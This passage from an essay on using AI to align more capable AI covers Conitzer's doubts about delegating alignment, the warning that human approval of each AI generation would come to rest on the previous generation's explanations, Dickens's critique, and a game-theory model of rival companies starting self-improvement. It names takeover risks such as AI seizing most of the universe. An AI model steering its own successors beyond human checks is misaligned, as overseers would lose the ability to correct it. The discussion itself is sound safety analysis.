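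He considers one possible exception, in which the AI simulates real people and consults them along the way. Nobody can do this now, and perfect simulations would raise the question of whether the simulated people were conscious. An imperfect simulation would depend on the AI's learned model of human beings, which is part of what people were trying to get right.

Conitzer's argument shows that people can't delegate aligning the first AI, but not that this is as hard as aligning the whole series. Training an AI to do honest, human-level research may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, which is the hope behind the plan. But Conitzer doubts that people can do this last piece of human work well when they don't agree on what they're afraid of. At a workshop in October 2026, his group tried to list the conditions under which letting AI start improving itself would make sense. Suggestions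 ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't send out probes and take over most of the universe.

People could keep some control by automating only part of the research and approving each generation of AI themselves. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but expects this control to weaken. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a program that had labelled the defendant "high-risk". Judges know their job well and such programs are fairly simple, whereas people approving the tenth generation would be relying on the ninth to explain it. He calls automated alignment better than nothing if self-improvement will happen anyway, but a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, if people rely on it for safety.

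### A problem of unknown difficulty and an untried method

In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, Michael Dickens (2025) argues that people can reject the plan without settling any of these details. He thinks companies that hope to use AI to align superintelligence are admitting that they can't solve the problem themselves. They don't know how hard it is, and they plan to solve it with a method nobody has used. He compares them to a space agency that builds rockets out of wood because nobody has invented metalworking. The agency has no idea what material could survive burning rocket fuel, but it reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak.

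Dickens's description of the companies is a little unfair, since a company might want AI to do the research because it is faster, not because people could never do it. The method has also now been tried to some extent, since an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 has improved the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. But that was one small step, and Dickens could reasonably call it oak. His main point doesn't depend on the plan being hopeless, because a plan with a good chance of working can still be reckless if failure would kill everyone.

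He thinks the best defence of the plan is that if a careful company doesn't build superintelligence this way, another will build it with worse methods. He disagrees but understands the position. He objects that companies don't say this in their published plans, and thinks they should call the plan frighteningly risky and push for a global halt. By hiding how hard the problem is, they make it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

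Conitzer's game theory helps show when the defence works. Two companies each decide whether to start an AI improving itself. A company that starts gains 1, but if either starts, each company suffers expected damage of 1.5. Suppose the danger is the same whether one or both start, because such AI either always ends in disaster or never does. If neither starts, both get 0. If one starts, it gets −0.5 and the other gets −1.5. If both start, each gets −0.5.

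A company that expects its rival to start will therefore start too, because −0.5 is better than −1.5. If it expects its rival to wait, it will also wait, because it can't gain by starting alone. Both are better off if both wait. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, but both would be safer if neither lit any.

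The result changes if the risks add up, for example because each company's AI could go wrong separately. With the same numbers, a company whose rival has already started gets −1.5 if it waits and −2 if it starts too, so it should wait whatever the rival does. At a lower risk of 0.75 per company, each is better off starting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the only case that is a true Prisoner's Dilemma, where the companies would need an enforceable agreement.
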